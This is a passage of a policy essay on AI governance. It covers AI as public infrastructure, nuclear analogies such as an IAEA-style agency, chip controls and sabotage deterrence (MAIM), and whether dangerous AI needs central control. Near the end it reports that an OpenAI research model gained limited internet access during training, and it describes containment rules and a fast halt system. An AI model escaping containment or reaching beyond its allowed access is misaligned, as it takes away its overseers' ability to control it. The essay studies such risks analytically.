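A government can also provide a service itself. Narechania and Sitaraman propose a public option, a public service that competes with private ones and so pushes them to lower prices and improve quality. They mention a supercomputer that Japan planned for companies developing AI, and the National AI Research Resource, a plan to give American researchers computing power and data. They worry that the American plan would spend public money on renting from the same few cloud companies. They also suggest a cooperative owned by universities and other users, with no outside shareholders to profit from higher prices.

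The European Union's plans are larger. In November 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that Europe planned to build seven large AI computing centres, or "gigafactories", for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua. She linked them to technological sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign suppliers. But whether a small company or a university can use a centre on European soil still depends on who owns it, how it divides up time on the chips, and what it charges.

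Frischmann's distinction suggests that public money would do the most good by funding computing power for researchers who give away their results. Companies that sell AI products can pay for their own, but these researchers often can't pay as much as their work is worth to everyone else. A public centre that mainly served large firms would help Europe's AI industry but would add little that those firms couldn't buy themselves.

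### Would the boom leave anything behind?

Public ownership looks more attractive if a crash would leave useful equipment for others to take over. Kshirsagar, in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, argues that this happened with railways, electricity and telecommunications but may not happen with AI. American railways went bankrupt after the panic of 1873, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the track, but farmers still gained from reaching distant markets. Samuel Insull's electricity business collapsed in 1932 and cost investors over $2 billion, but its power plants ran for decades and factories reorganised around electric motors. After the telecommunications crash of the early 2000s, internet companies used the fibre that bankrupt firms had laid.

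The owners could not keep these gains for themselves. They charged by weight, kilowatt-hour or bandwidth rather than taking a share of their customers' profits. They couldn't see much of what their customers did, and they found it hard to enter those businesses themselves. Law was part of the reason, but its effect came late. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 had little effect on railway rates for almost twenty years.

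Kshirsagar thinks AI differs because its chips are useful for only one to three years, so little of value would remain after a crash. This is the weakest part of his argument. In their 2025 accounts, Google's parent company, Alphabet, spread the cost of servers over six years and Meta over five and a half. Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. Longer periods make profits look better, so these may be too long. But a chip that has been paid for is worth running as long as its work earns more than its electricity and upkeep cost. After a crash, a new owner could buy it for very little, and more efficient software would let it do more. The buildings and power connections would last much longer. Even so, five or six years is far less than the life of a railway track, so a public buyer would get a bargain for a few years and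 then have to pay for new chips.

Kshirsagar's argument about who keeps the gains is stronger. Companies that sell access to models can see what their customers use them for, and they already sell competing products. The price per token resembles the price per kilowatt-hour, but no regulator limits it. The companies also need the money. According to Brookings, J.P. Morgan estimated that AI products would have to bring in $650 billion a year to give investors a 10 per cent return. A law can't make chips last longer, but it can require equal terms for all customers, a requirement that eventually limited the railways. Kshirsagar also hopes that open-weight models could be AI's equivalent of the leftover fibre, and these models don't wear out.

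### Who says "infrastructure", and what do they want?

AI companies mostly use the word "infrastructure" to ask for speed and money. OpenAI made its comparison with highways while asking for relief from state rules. In the October 2025 letter that described its Stargate sites, it also asked the US government to extend a 35 per cent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in May 2025 that AI is infrastructure like the internet and electricity. He has urged every country to build its own, for which Nvidia would sell many of the chips.

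Governments also want speed, and sometimes control. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) reports that in June 2026 his administration made Anthropic withdraw its two most powerful models, and that OpenAI's next model had to wait for approval. Such control limits any duty to serve, because a company can't owe everyone a service that the government has told it to withhold.

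Critics also call AI a utility, to ask for access to it and public authority over it. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) argues that models resemble the electricity system closely enough to justify similar regulation. *Artificial Power* (2025), by the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, argues that the push to build AI infrastructure uses taxpayers' support to protect the largest companies' lead. Ramzanali told the Senate that at least 37 states subsidise data centres. In Missouri a company can avoid state and local sales taxes by creating 10 jobs and investing $25 million. He would replace such subsidies with a minimum fee, paid by the company to any community willing to accept a data centre.

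Some of these requests are compatible, since a government can subsidise a company and demand access in return. In 1860 Congress helped pay for a telegraph line across the continent on the condition that the company send messages in the order it received them. A government that subsidises a data centre today could require its owner to sell part of the computing power to any lawful customer at a published price.

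## How far does the comparison with nuclear weapons hold?

People who call AI a form of infrastructure usually want to widen access to it, while those who compare it to nuclear weapons usually want to restrict it. People who want to restrict it fear that a terrorist could use a model to design a disease, or that one country could use AI to dominate the others. They have borrowed ideas from the history of the bomb, including international inspectors, controls on a scarce ingredient, and threats that deter a rival. Each idea relies on a different fact about nuclear weapons, so the comparison can hold for one and fail for another.

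### What researchers take from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles and reports, and kept those that examined a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations about AI. The 43 works deal with four problems.

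Some comparisons focus on the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945, when physicists knew a bomb might be possible but nobody had built one. The physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to keep their fission research secret, with limited success at best. Soviet spies later infiltrated the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes that AI developers can't rely on secrecy for a long lead, so they shouldn't leave safety work until just before they build a powerful system.

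Most scholars in the review reject the phrase "arms race" for AI as a whole because AI is not a single weapon, though they accept that armies could race to adopt it. In a model that combines arms races with patent races, spending more on safety can increase the risk if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.

A further group proposes international agencies and treaties. The rest discuss how a country should regulate dangerous AI at home, and draw on nuclear power, aviation and other risky industries. They suggest that developers should have to show that certain risks fall below a set threshold, that one outside body should oversee them, and that companies should report accidents and near misses. Hatz finds this group quite optimistic. Its nuclear lessons come from running power stations safely, and would apply even if nuclear weapons didn't exist.

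Hatz's main conclusion is that the comparison can be useful even when the two technologies are not much alike. It provides terms, such as "deterrence" and "stability", for describing competition between powerful states. It also provides warnings, such as the failure of the 1946 Baruch Plan, in which the United States proposed that an international body control uranium and all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve the American lead, and rivals would probably see an AI agreement that locked in one country's advantage the same way. Nuclear history also widens the range of options that people take seriously, since governments once discussed giving up the most powerful weapon in the world.

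This is a good defence of reading nuclear history, but it makes the comparison almost impossible to refute, because a nuclear policy that suits AI counts as a model and one that doesn't counts as a warning. Hatz also included only works that drew lessons from the comparison, which favours it. The differences between the two technologies matter much more when somebody argues that AI needs inspectors because nuclear weapons do.

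### An atomic agency for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from power stations to weapons. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, accept the agency's inspectors, and get access to peaceful nuclear technology in return. Each country declares its nuclear material. Inspectors measure it, fit seals and cameras, and return to compare what they find with the records. If they can't account for some of the material, the agency can report the country to the United Nations Security Council.

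In 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task. Other proposals would have such an agency set safety standards, do research and help countries use AI safely. An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would need governments or companies to declare their large data centres and training runs, and inspectors who could visit the data centres and test the models.

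The strongest objection is that inspectors can detect stolen uranium because the plant has less of it, but copying a file of model weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. The software also changes much faster than an international body usually works. And the IAEA has trouble enforcing its rules even on uranium. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later.

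One reply is that inspectors should count physical things such as chips instead. Mauricio Baker, whose study of nuclear arms control Hatz reviewed, argues that checking an AI treaty that covers such things could become about as hard as checking nuclear treaties, which governments managed to do, provided somebody develops the methods and institutions beforehand.

That would deal with the accounting but leave a political problem. The 1968 treaty recognised five nuclear powers and let them keep their weapons, and the inspections fall mainly on other countries. An AI agency that copied this arrangement would inspect most of the world and largely exempt the United States and China, whose companies build the strongest models. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted the treaty only after each had become vulnerable to the other and wanted to stop the bomb from spreading, according to a study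 by Boudreaux and colleagues that Hatz cites. They argue that a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows how far they were from one in November 2026.

Many of the researchers have therefore given up on copying any one institution. They expect several bodies with overlapping duties, perhaps one that summarises the science, as the UN's climate panel does, and another that sets safety standards, as its civil aviation agency does. These would be easier to create than a nuclear-style inspectorate but would have much less power over a government that refused to cooperate.

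### Chips in place of uranium

Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is the kind a bomb needs, and weapons makers usually raise that share to about 90 per cent. This takes large, specialised plants, so governments can slow the spread of nuclear weapons by watching the uranium and the equipment, even though the physics is in textbooks. Advocates of compute governance want to control AI in a similar way, through the chips it needs. Training one of the most capable models takes an enormous number of advanced chips, and only a few companies can make them. A government can restrict who buys the chips, keep track of where they are, and refuse them to countries that reject safety rules. Chips for Peace, a proposal named after President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, would have member countries regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits widely, and together withhold the ingredients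 for it from countries that stayed out.

Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who made one of the fullest cases for this approach in 2024, also listed the limits of the parallel. Chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they give off no radiation. The nuclear case also has no equivalent to the release of model weights, which lets people download a finished model over the internet. Running that model takes far fewer chips than training it. OpenAI, for example, designed its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to run on a single data-centre chip.

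Another difference is that a company can rent chips on another continent and use them over the internet, whereas a country can't enrich uranium in a plant it has no access to. Three days before President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Commerce Department also moved to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story on AsiaOne. Officials who want to control chips as they control uranium therefore have to monitor cloud companies' customers as well as chip shipments.

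The main reply to the detection problem is that inspectors can look for data centres instead of individual chips. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that the data centres that train the best models cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that a government can't easily hide them underground. This is a good answer for training, but it does little about copying, because a thief who has a finished model's weights doesn't need a data centre of that size. Chip controls can therefore delay a country that wants to build the strongest models itself, but they can't take back a model already in circulation.

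The American controls also lack the shared purpose that helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Washington and Moscow both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, whereas the United States uses chip controls against its main competitor. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to make its own. He thought China was probably many years behind. If he is right, the controls may work for some time, but they also give China a strong reason to build an industry that Washington can't cut off. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two countries were still arguing about the controls when the leaders met.

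### Deterrence by sabotage

The most ambitious of the borrowed ideas comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

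MAIM rests on the claim that the only country with superintelligence might invent weapons so quickly that it could disarm even nuclear-armed rivals. Its rivals couldn't trust it to hold back. The most likely way to get there is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation builds a better one. Rivals would try to stop this before it succeeded. They could sabotage the project secretly, attack it openly with computer viruses, or bomb the data centre as a last resort. If every government expects that response, none has much reason to start. Hendrycks and colleagues think this kind of deterrence will emerge anyway, and want governments to make it safer by agreeing on what would provoke sabotage, setting out the steps of escalation in advance, and letting each other verify what they are doing.

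MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence more than its name suggests. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, and Oscar Delaney argue that it lacks some of what made MAD work, such as reliable retaliation and certainty about who had attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't need either, because sabotage comes before the threat is complete, not after an attack. They say it has more in common with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme than with MAD.

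If so, the record of sabotage is the right evidence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives three precedents: Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's bomb project, US and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's programme, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. Germany never built a bomb, partly because of sabotage. North Korea did build one. Iran's programme was still an issue many years after the cyberattacks. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons. These cases suggest that sabotage can delay a determined programme but seldom ends one on its own.

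A more damaging objection is that the threat of sabotage gives a country little reason not to try. The RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues point out that a country loses its project whether it gives it up or another country sabotages it. David Abecassis makes a similar argument.

Suppose a project costs C, would be worth V to the government if it succeeded, and has a probability p of escaping sabotage. If sabotage destroys only the project, it is worth attempting on average whenever pV is greater than C. A government considering a nuclear attack must also count D, the destruction of its own country, so pV would have to exceed C + (1 − p)D, where p is now the chance of escaping retaliation. D is so large that almost no prize is worth the risk. MAIM has no D, and its supporters believe that V is close to total power over every rival. That belief would lead a country to sabotage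 its rivals' projects, but it also makes the country's own project more tempting.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can help even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which raises C, and might choose less risky research methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignored repeated warnings, others would know its intentions and could consider stronger measures. This is partly convincing, because extra costs slow a project down and they present MAIM only as a way to gain some years until countries can move to a more stable arrangement. But the stronger measures would have to supply the missing D, and between countries with nuclear weapons that means a threat of war.

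The value of p could also change. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that the arrangement is stable only if each side can see what the other is building and sabotage it. Better AI might take that ability away. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that improved monitoring could make secret sabotage impractical, and if projects also became very resistant to cyberattacks, only the threat of missiles would remain. Abecassis adds that a recursion might take days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months or years. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, discussing an earlier proposal to enforce a halt with airstrikes on data centres, notes that any plan of this kind assumes a stage of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt early enough. Nobody knows whether that stage exists, and a government that guessed wrong might bomb a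 harmless data centre or miss a dangerous one.

### How much like a weapon is AI in 2026?

Critics also object to the comparison itself. They say that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies develop it, that it is easy to copy because it is software, and that it has had no Hiroshima. Copying is the main weakness in the plans for inspectors and chip controls. The other objections need checking against events since most of the works in Hatz's review appeared.

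Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of device, and a country that gives them up loses nothing that its citizens use every day. People use AI across the economy, so a ban would disrupt far more. Harmful and legitimate uses of AI are also hard to tell apart. Hatz discusses the work of Hickey, who argues that future AI agreements will need clear technical differences between permitted and restricted systems. Hickey draws this lesson from the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union banned a class of medium-range missiles. Nuclear inspectors can look for highly enriched uranium, but an AI model that finds security flaws for a software company can also find them for a criminal.

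AI already comes closest to being a weapon in hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model because of its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations to help them secure their software. Possible targets can use such a model to find and repair their own weaknesses, which they could not do with a bomb. A head start also matters more here than with bombs. A software flaw stays fixed once defenders have repaired it, so delaying attackers' access to the same ability by a few months can help a lot. Non-proliferation aims to keep the bomb away from most countries indefinitely, while a restriction on a hacking model can be useful without lasting nearly that long.

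Officials also describe AI as a weapon already in use. Bessent said in November 2026 that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. AsiaOne's report of the interview gives no examples, and a minister who wants to protect American companies' lead has a reason to stress the threat. But there is concern in China too. A text from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that AI is lowering the barriers to sophisticated attacks and that a cyber incident involving AI could look like deliberate escalation. It also warns that individuals or small groups might gain biological capabilities that only advanced state laboratories once had. This warning is about what could happen, so it is weaker support than evidence that somebody has gained such capabilities.

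Military use fits the nuclear comparison less well. An army that uses AI to analyse intelligence, plan operations or choose targets uses its existing weapons more effectively. This may be very dangerous, particularly if commanders trust the system too much, but no explosion or warhead marks when a country has acquired the capability. Governments can also get the technology from the civilian market, for example as open-weight models.

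The US government ran the atomic bomb project, whereas companies train the leading AI models with mostly private money. This difference has become a weaker objection to the comparison, because a government can take charge of a private technology, as the Trump administration did when it made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026. That does not settle whether dangerous technology has to end up under such central control.

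People who say that AI has had no Hiroshima mean that no single event has convinced every government of the danger. In August 1945 everyone could see what the bomb did, while experts still disagree about how dangerous AI is. This helps explain why governments haven't created an AI inspectorate. But Hiroshima didn't quickly produce a nuclear inspectorate either. The Baruch Plan failed within a few years, the IAEA opened twelve years after the bombing, and the treaty that gave its inspectors their main job came another eleven years later. By then, several more countries had the bomb. The shock made governments willing to discuss radical ideas, but rivalry between the superpowers kept them from adopting any.

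### What the United States and China have agreed

Governments have borrowed less from nuclear history than researchers have. So far, the US and Chinese governments have taken up the practice of talking to each other to keep an accident from becoming a war. After Trump visited China in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two governments had agreed to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

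The written commitments date from Xi's state visit to the United States in September. The White House published its version in a fact sheet (2026), and the Chinese government published a list of eight outcomes. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two side by side. In both, the countries agree to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American text calls AI "SI", for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name, and promises the next meeting by November, as Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) also reported. The Chinese text uses "AI" and promises the meeting in November. Xinhua's list also includes a plan for the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, which ABC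 News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported alongside the AI channel.

The ChinaTechNews headline compares the channel to a nuclear hotline, and the comparison partly holds. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, so that each could ask the other what was going on. An AI channel could help in the situation the Tsinghua text describes, in which one side mistakes a cyber incident for an attack. But a president who receives a call about a missile can usually find out whether his own forces launched it. An AI incident might begin with a company, a criminal or a program acting in a way nobody intended, and the government receiving the call might know no more than the caller.

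The November statements about human control have a weaker status. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), China's written account of the Shenzhen meeting, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and make sure that it always stays under human control. It does not mention military decisions. The claim that the leaders agreed on those comes from Bessent, who spoke to CNBC the next day.

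Bessent also described the arrangement inconsistently. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI shouldn't act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The first wording would stop a drone from choosing its own target, while the last would allow it if a person had ordered the operation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

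An earlier promise was narrower but firmer. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. Commanders would make that decision very rarely and with great care. A rule for all military decisions would cover thousands of small ones, and an officer who approves a machine's recommendations every few seconds is "involved" but doesn't have much control.

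Neither promise comes with a way to check it. Under the treaties that limited nuclear missiles, each side could count the other's launchers with satellites and inspectors, but no satellite can show whether a person or a program approved a strike, and a general could switch from one to the other by changing a setting. Each government still has its own reason to keep such a promise, because a commander who lets software start a war has lost control of his own forces. That reason weakens if either side comes to believe that waiting for human approval would lose the battle.

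## Does dangerous AI require centralised control?

A promise that humans will control AI does not specify which humans. A few people in a strict chain of command control nuclear weapons, and many who fear AI expect it to need the same arrangement. In Winner's terms, they are calling AI inherently political. He supported that kind of claim with two nuclear cases, the atom bomb and plutonium fuel. The plutonium case can be checked because governments have made very different choices about plutonium since the 1970s.

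### From the bomb to the fuel factory

Winner thought the atom bomb clearly needs a centralised, rigidly hierarchical chain of command, and that its internal social system "must be authoritarian; there is no other way." But a bomb would explode just as well if a committee or a gang controlled it. The chain of command is necessary only for owners who want to avoid losing a bomb or setting one off by mistake.

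The argument also applies to ordinary business that involves plutonium. Some of the uranium in a reactor turns into plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate from the spent fuel. A factory can then mix the plutonium with uranium to make new fuel, a process the industry calls recycling. Ayres (1975), in *Policing Plutonium*, a law review article that Winner relied on, asked how recycling would affect civil liberties in the United States.

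Ayres started from the fact that spent fuel is very hard to steal, because its radioactive waste makes heavy lead containers necessary. Once a plant has separated the plutonium, one person may be able to carry it. The technique for building a crude bomb was already public, so plutonium was the only ingredient a private group lacked. Careful accounting couldn't solve the problem, because the rules allowed an error of 0.5 per cent. A plant that handled a tonne of plutonium could be missing five kilograms without breaking the limit, and the Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms.

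The safeguards would therefore have to cover people as well as material. In 1974 Congress authorised investigations into the "character, associations, and loyalty" of plutonium workers. At a Kerr-McGee fuel plant in Oklahoma, managers were already giving workers lie detector tests. They asked whether the workers belonged to the union, had talked to reporters or had had an affair with a colleague, and demoted anyone who refused.

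Thieves might also come from outside. A report to the Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated the industry, recommended infiltrating groups that might attack and preparing for a raid by fifteen trained men. Ayres doubted that judges would resist such surveillance, since they had refused none of the 816 applications for wiretap warrants in 1971 and only five of 860 in 1972. If somebody stole plutonium, the police would have to search inside buildings, because instruments can't easily detect well-wrapped plutonium from a distance. Ayres feared citywide searches and temporary martial law.

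Winner was especially interested in what would happen to public debate. Once the plants were running, he thought, people who objected on grounds of liberty would look like dreamers. The whole argument has four premises:

1. Anyone who got hold of the material could cause a catastrophe.
2. Only tight control of the material and the people who handle it can make that risk acceptable.
3. The control can't stop at the factory gate, because some of the possible thieves are outside.
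4. Once the technology is in use, the danger overrides other moral reasons, such as privacy or workers' rights.

Ayres drew a moderate conclusion from this. He wanted the government to count the loss of liberty against recycling before allowing it, and he doubted that even severe safeguards would stop every thief.

### What happened to plutonium

In April 1977, before anyone could test the prediction in the United States, President Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing and recycling. He cited the spread of nuclear weapons, along with scientific and economic evidence, and said that nuclear power could be viable without reprocessing. President Reagan lifted the deferral in October 1981 and left the next step to private companies, according to the GAO, Congress's auditing office. Commercial reprocessing had still not resumed when Carter died, according to a tribute by the campaign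 group SRS Watch (2024).

The US government adopted some of the surveillance that Ayres feared, even though it had no commercial plutonium trade to protect. After the attacks of September 2001, it tapped international calls without warrants. A technology can give a government a reason to take such powers, but governments also take them for other reasons.

France went ahead with recycling. It separates plutonium at La Hague, in the north-west, and has made fuel from it at Marcoule, in the south. Global Chance, a French group critical of the industry, points out that recycling requires extra journeys, and that a vehicle can't have barriers as thick as a building's. In 2003 a ministerial order made information about nuclear materials, including details of their transport, a defence secret, according to *Question écrite n° 27324*, a question to the government from the member of parliament Lignières-Cassou.

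France also adopted the kind of vetting that Ayres predicted. After a series of intrusions at civil nuclear sites, the government created a special command in 2016 to check people who need access to them. It can consult nine databases, including police records and a list of suspected radicals. *Commission d'enquête sur la sûreté et la sécurité des installations nucléaires* (Pompili, 2018), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, quotes the interior minister's figures. The command carried out 125,000 checks in eight months and gave 753 unfavourable opinions, most often because of regular drug use, followed by theft, fraud and violence. Fifteen concerned radicalisation. The minister's list of reasons doesn't include union membership or opposition to nuclear power, the kind of grounds that worried Ayres.

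Protesters have more reason to complain. In April 2024 the government authorised the gendarmerie, a police force with military status, to keep a file on people involved in events that reveal a risk to nuclear security. Greenpeace France and other groups sued. The Conseil d'État (2025), France's highest administrative court, accepted that such an event might consist mainly of free expression or protest, but ruled that recording some of the participants did not restrict their freedom excessively. The file can include people who were only passively involved, and even victims, but not people who just happened to be there. The authorities can keep the data for up to five years after the person's latest recorded event, and the person has no right to object.

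French law has also become more open over the same period. According to the legal scholar Prieur, secrecy was the rule throughout the French administration until 1978, and access to documents has been the rule since then. A 2006 law on nuclear transparency gave the nuclear regulator, now called ASNR, independent status. Pompili's inquiry heard 83 people under oath and held only four of its 43 hearings in private. But its members could not read the directive that lists the threats nuclear operators must be able to resist, because the state had classified it.

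France has the vetting, the secrecy and some surveillance of dissenters, but it remains a democracy in which campaigners can sue the government and members of parliament can question it. It gave the police emergency powers in November 2015, including house searches without a judge's warrant, because of the gun and suicide bomb attacks in Paris, not because of nuclear power. The French case supports a weak version of the prediction and counts against the claim of some 1970s critics that relying on nuclear power safely might require a totalitarian state.

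The effect of plutonium itself is harder to isolate, because the vetting and the file cover the whole nuclear sector and France would probably want to guard its reactors even if it stopped recycling. Transport secrecy is the measure most closely connected with plutonium. A better test would compare France with a country that has many reactors and the same terrorist threat but no recycling.

### Do reactors and autocrats go together?

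Most researchers who compare nuclear power and political systems across countries study which countries adopt it. Neumann, Sorge and colleagues (2020), in *Democratic quality and nuclear power*, studied 166 countries from 1960 to 2017 and found that less democratic ones were more likely to introduce nuclear power. Sorge, Kemfert and colleagues (2020), in *Nuclear Power Worldwide*, found that countries planning their first reactors, such as Belarus and the United Arab Emirates, tended to have less democratic freedom.

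Brutschin, Cherp and Jewell disagreed in *Failing the formative phase* (2021). They limited their sample to 79 countries that had expressed interest in nuclear power and had a large enough electricity grid for it. Regime type made no statistically significant difference to adoption. Fast growth in electricity demand raised the odds of adoption more than tenfold, and dependence on imported fuel tripled them. They suggest two reasons why the earlier result could be misleading. The Soviet Union supplied reactors to its undemocratic allies in eastern Europe, and many countries became democratic in the same years that the most suitable markets for reactors were running out.

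This is a convincing criticism, and it leaves the effect of democracy uncertain. The study also found that countries with more liberalised electricity markets had about half the odds of adopting nuclear power, which fits Winner's argument quite well. Reactors cost a great deal and take decades to pay off, so investors want a state that will protect them from competition. Nuclear power may therefore be better suited to state management of electricity, which both democracies and dictatorships have practised.

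Neither kind of study shows how reactors affect a country after it builds them. To find out, researchers would have to measure civil liberties before and after adoption, and compare the changes with those in similar countries that never built a reactor.

### A chain of command inside the laboratory

With AI, the second premise has the best support where developers train the most capable models. In September 2026 an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes the current rules. Frontier training runs have no live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A model must also pass a review before it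 moves from research to use by staff, and then to release.

Plutonium needs guards because people might steal it. An AI system that can act on a computer might find a way out on its own, which gives a laboratory a reason for strict control that Winner's examples lacked.

Thirty-five seconds is too short for a meeting or a vote, so this is closer to Engels's ship in danger than to his cotton mill. But more than one person can be allowed to use a central switch. Many factories let any worker stop the whole assembly line. An AI company could give the same power to its safety staff or an outside inspector, and require senior approval only to restart. So although the technology makes a fast stop necessary, people can choose who may order one.

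Voters in a democracy can remove the person at the top of the nuclear chain of command, but not the executives and board who control OpenAI. So even if powerful AI needs tight control, that alone doesn't justify leaving the control with whoever built it.

Several proposals would add a public authority. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) proposed safety standards for the most capable models, along with requiring developers to register and report, and discussed licences as one way to enforce the standards. The Trump administration went further in June 2026 and made Anthropic withdraw two models, without a licensing law. A licence can limit power as well as concentrate it, because a law can set out the grounds for a refusal and let the company appeal. An informal order from a president's officials gives the company much less protection.

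### Models that nobody commands

Open-weight models show that AI does not strictly require central control. People can run them without a chain of command, vetting or the developer's permission, and the best of them are only some months behind closed models.

Someone who believes in central control can answer that the bomb would also work without it. On this view, central control is needed for safety, and open models have been tolerable so far only because they weren't dangerous enough. That could be true, but the argument then applies only to models with particular abilities, and somebody has to show that a given model has them. OpenAI seems to distinguish between models in this way, because it has published the weights of some while keeping its strongest ones closed.

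Winner's distinction also allows for a change of design. Ayres mentioned spiking plutonium with highly radioactive material so that thieves couldn't handle it easily. O'Brien and colleagues tried something similar with AI in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), removing text about biological threats from an open model's training data. The model kept its other abilities and resisted attempts to teach it the missing knowledge, even with 300 million tokens of further training. It could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so the method is only a partial solution. The method would also be harder to apply to hacking, because writing good software requires much of the same knowledge.

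Central control becomes harder to sustain as training takes less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that continues, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ the year after. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, though President Trump later revoked the order. That threshold would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, because they were trained with fewer operations, according to Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

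Unlike the plutonium needed for a bomb, the resources needed for a given AI ability shrink by five-sixths every year. To keep that ability out of reach, a government would have to supervise more developers each year, then smaller companies, and perhaps eventually private individuals. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, considers an extreme case in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with simple materials. Bostrom argued that such a society might survive only by watching nearly everyone all the time, though he didn't recommend that anyone build such a system.

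If a model could help one person kill thousands, publishing it would strengthen the case for watching everyone, just as recycling spent nuclear fuel would have put plutonium within reach of more people. Strict control of a few laboratories may therefore allow a government to leave everyone else alone, which complicates the usual debate, where open models stand for freedom and closed ones for control. Carter's decision worked roughly like this, since the country kept its reactors but gave up the stage that would have needed the most policing. The argument weakens if the dangerous ability becomes cheap to obtain within a year or two, because central control would then provide only a short delay.

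### Watching the users

Ayres's third premise seems to apply differently to AI. He expected the worst intrusions after a theft, when the police would search the whole country for the stolen material. Searching for stolen model weights would be pointless because nobody could be sure of finding every copy. AI therefore gives a government little reason to conduct mass searches and much more reason to prevent theft and monitor how people use models.

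That kind of watching is easy with closed models. In 1975 the FBI needed an informer or a wiretap to learn what a suspect was planning, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers receives every question its customers ask. It can screen them for signs of a planned attack, which may save lives, but it also holds a record of what people ask about their health, marriages and politics. People who run an open-weight model on their own computer create no such record.

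More than a billion people use AI, so even accurate screening would flag many innocent users. If companies screened a billion people and wrongly flagged one in ten thousand, investigators would have to sort through 100,000 innocent people, probably to find very few real plotters. The French vetting found very few cases of radicalisation, even among people who had asked to enter a nuclear site. Ayres worried that everyone would become a suspect if any member of the public might be a plutonium thief. Monitoring AI users carries the same risk on a larger scale.

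### Does AI lean towards one kind of politics?

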